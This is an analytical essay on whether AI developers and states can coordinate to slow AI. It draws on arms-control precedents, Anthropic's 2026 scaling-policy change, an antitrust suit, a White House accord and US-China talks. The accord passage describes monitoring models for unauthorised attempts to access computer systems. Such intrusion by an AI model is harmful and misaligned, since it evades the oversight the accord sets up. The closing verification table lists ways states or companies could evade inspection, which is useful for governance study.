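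The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. After signing it, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts argued about the cause until President Yeltsin acknowledged the military's role in 1992.

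Ken Alibek, a senior manager of the programme, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were doing the same until he toured their sites in 1991. A stag hunt can fail this way because people who cannot check on their rivals may assume the worst. Negotiators spent years drafting an inspection protocol, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put companies' secrets at risk. Yet the United States had ended its own offensive programme in 1969 without waiting for a treaty, partly because it could rely on nuclear weapons.

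No treaty with inspectors covers heritable genome editing either. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Other scientists condemned him, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison. A 2020 survey of national policies found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant rules prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it.

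This is weak evidence about rivalry because few people have had much to gain from embryo editing so far. It could harm the child, embryo screening already helps most couples at risk of passing on a serious disease, and a country would wait decades for any advantage. A better test will come if embryo editing becomes safe and useful. By 2025 several American start-ups were planning research on it.

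AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI's likely course, has collected examples of other technologies that people did not pursue despite incentives to do so. In a 2022 essay on slowing AI, its co-founder Katja Grace listed human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, among others. An American regulation discouraged work on strep A vaccines from 1979 until officials revoked it in 2005, although the infection was killing about half a million people a year.

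Grace's list disproves the claim that people always build whatever would be profitable. It is weaker evidence about rivals, because in many of her cases a regulator or profession held back when no competitor was threatening to win by going ahead. She was also looking for restraint, so the list cannot show how often restraint fails. Her most relevant example may be human genetic modification, which countries have largely avoided without explicitly coordinating. If most people find a technology repugnant, they may not want what they would gain by developing it first.

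### Restraining a product and restraining improvement

Most of these agreements covered a product or a particular use of a technology. Negotiators can define a banned gas or a nuclear bomb, and inspectors can recognise one. The members of the Montreal Protocol could give up chlorofluorocarbons while their chemists kept improving refrigerators. An agreement to slow a self-expanding process would have to restrain improvement, including improvements nobody has thought of yet.

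Recombinant DNA comes closer to a self-expanding process, because the technique speeds up research throughout biology. But the scientists at Asilomar mainly changed how people did the work and did not try to limit how fast biology advanced. Genentech, the first company to commercialise the technique, opened in 1976.

Nuclear test bans are probably the nearest precedent. Designers who cannot test a new warhead are less sure that it will work, so a ban slows improvement without anyone having to inspect their ideas. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the air, under water and in space, and moved their tests underground. A complete ban opened for signature in 1996 but has never come into force. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have set off a nuclear explosion between 1999 and 2025. Seismometers can detect all but very small tests,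 so violators are likely to be caught. Weapons laboratories turned to computer simulation, which suggests that limiting experiments slows improvement without stopping it.

The record therefore gives the most support to agreements on particular uses of AI, such as a ban on letting it launch nuclear weapons. It gives less support to slowing AI research, where the rewards are much larger than they were for Berg's colleagues. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are spending more, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. Better AI also has no obvious substitute, whereas chlorofluorocarbons did. But only a few companies can work at the frontier, and they need huge numbers of chips. Supporters of pacing also want a delay of months or years, which is a smaller sacrifice for rivals than giving up a technology for good.

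### What the companies have agreed

In February 2026 Anthropic decided it could no longer promise to pause training on its own. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that under the old policy, the company would have stopped training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. The company blames a "collective action problem" for the change in the new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this situation had not yet arisen.

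Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. An appendix lists commitments that Anthropic will keep if it is confident that other developers are doing the same. The appendix is still in the 8 July version, the fourth revision since February. Making commitments conditional is a reasonable strategy in a stag hunt, but if every company waits for the others, they will all keep racing.

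The change was narrower than some headlines suggested. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. The company later delayed training its next model without waiting for its rivals, so it may do more than the policy promises.

Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition when it announced the new policy. It had hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the tests did not prove that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by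 the time they finished. It is hard to alarm governments and rivals with such ambiguous evidence.

Acting first did have some effect. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its original 2023 policy. But copying a policy that requires little immediate sacrifice is easier than pausing when a rival is close behind.

Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the case rests largely on the events of 12 September, when Amodei proposed slowing down and the heads of the other companies publicly agreed. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but argue that a joint slowdown gives customers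 less for their money. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their claim that the law does not let competitors decide "that competition is too dangerous".

Whatever the court decides, the threat of damages makes it riskier for companies to have the conversations that a stag hunt requires. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver covering some discussions of safety. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the problem, since the companies would not have to agree among themselves.

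On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord that calls for four layers of control.

1. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for attempts to get into computer systems without permission.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it too.
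4. An independent committee of the board oversees the reports of both.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*, the accord sets no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise it and names no auditors. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already doing some of what the accord covers or had promised to. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained in 2023. The law firm also warns that the regular meetings at which signatories plan to set standards may raise competition concerns.

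CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies set deadlines for the accord on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees will "aim" to meet by the same date. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has hired an auditor, so these deadlines will give an early sign of how seriously the signatories take the accord. But the accord does not commit any company to slowing down, so keeping it would be only weak evidence that they could agree to slow down.

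### The United States and China

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, the U.S. and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both governments promised an exchange of views on risks and benefits by November and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

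On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping the technology under human control. That day, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

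The clearest result concerned military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without involving a human. Like the more successful historical agreements, this restrains one use of a technology. But outsiders would struggle to tell whether a person had made a decision or merely approved a machine's recommendation, and Bessent described no way to check.

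It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place separately from the summit. AsiaOne's account mentions no separate session, though Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that both leaders promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

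An incident channel could still be useful. If a swarm of AI agents attacked a Chinese network, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the attack. Washington and Moscow set up a direct line in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. Such a line makes mistakes less likely but does not reduce the incentive to race.

Trump has explained why that reward appeals to him. When he signed the accord, he described AI as a contest between the United States and China in which there would be no "second place", and promised never to "stifle" the technology. He said of cooperation with China, "we're leading. Why would I want to do anything?" If only one side can win, each gains exactly what the other loses, so no agreement can benefit both, as one could in a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

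That view holds only if the winner can benefit from winning. Someone who thinks a race could end in disaster for both sides has a reason to cooperate even while ahead. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev reached this conclusion about nuclear weapons in 1985, when they jointly declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Both countries then made large cuts to their arsenals, but by then they had lived with the danger for decades.

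### What rivals could check

A US-China agreement with real limits would need better checks than a promise between leaders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, considers how states could oversee work that uses thousands of advanced chips without exposing each other's secrets. It proposes six largely independent approaches, so that a state that evaded one could still be caught by another. They rely on security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people, for example through whistleblower protections. Baker and colleagues caution that many of the devices have not yet been built or properly tested.

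Some parts of AI development are much easier to observe than others.

| What to check | What inspectors could use | How a cheat might escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Sales records from the few companies that can make the best ones | Smuggling, or using chips sold before the records began |
| Data centres | Satellite images of large buildings and cooling equipment | Spreading the work over many small sites |
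| Power use | Grid connections, fuel deliveries and waste heat | Claiming that the power is for other computing |
| Training runs | Records of what each chip did, with spot checks | Falsifying records, or using undeclared chips |
| Software improvements | Interviews, whistleblowers and tests of finished models | Telling nobody about a new method |

Chips and power are the best starting point for inspectors because large training runs need so much of both. A run on 100,000 chips that use 700 watts each needs 70 megawatts before cooling, enough for tens of thousands of homes. But even small gaps in the records would matter. If inspectors could account for 99% of ten million advanced chips, the missing 1% would still be enough for a cluster of 100,000, about as large as the biggest in 2024.

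Inspectors need to know what chips are being used for as well as where they are. A developer could save copies of a model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors could rerun a few randomly chosen intervals on computers that both sides trust. If the results did not match, the developer's records would be false. If a developer had falsified 10% of the intervals, inspectors who reran 30 of them would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record, but if it had falsified only 1%, the chance would fall to 26%. Inspectors would also have to do this without learning the company's methods, which is why Baker and colleagues are interested in monitoring devices that could confirm compliance without revealing the work.

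Software improvements are the hardest to verify. A better training method may take up only a few pages of code, and a researcher can carry it to another company in his head. Chan and colleagues point out that companies can put software advances back into AI research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually depends on years of manufacturing and construction. AI agents improving the next model run on the same kind of chips as agents answering customers' questions, so inspectors cannot distinguish them using satellites or electricity meters.

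A cap on computing power would restrain software research indirectly, much as test bans limited what weapons designers could try. Companies would still learn from small experiments. Inspectors would have plenty of time to notice a large new data centre, but a company could start using a better training method the day it found one. If rivals can tolerate only a few months of undetected cheating, the earliest warning will probably have to come from people inside the companies.
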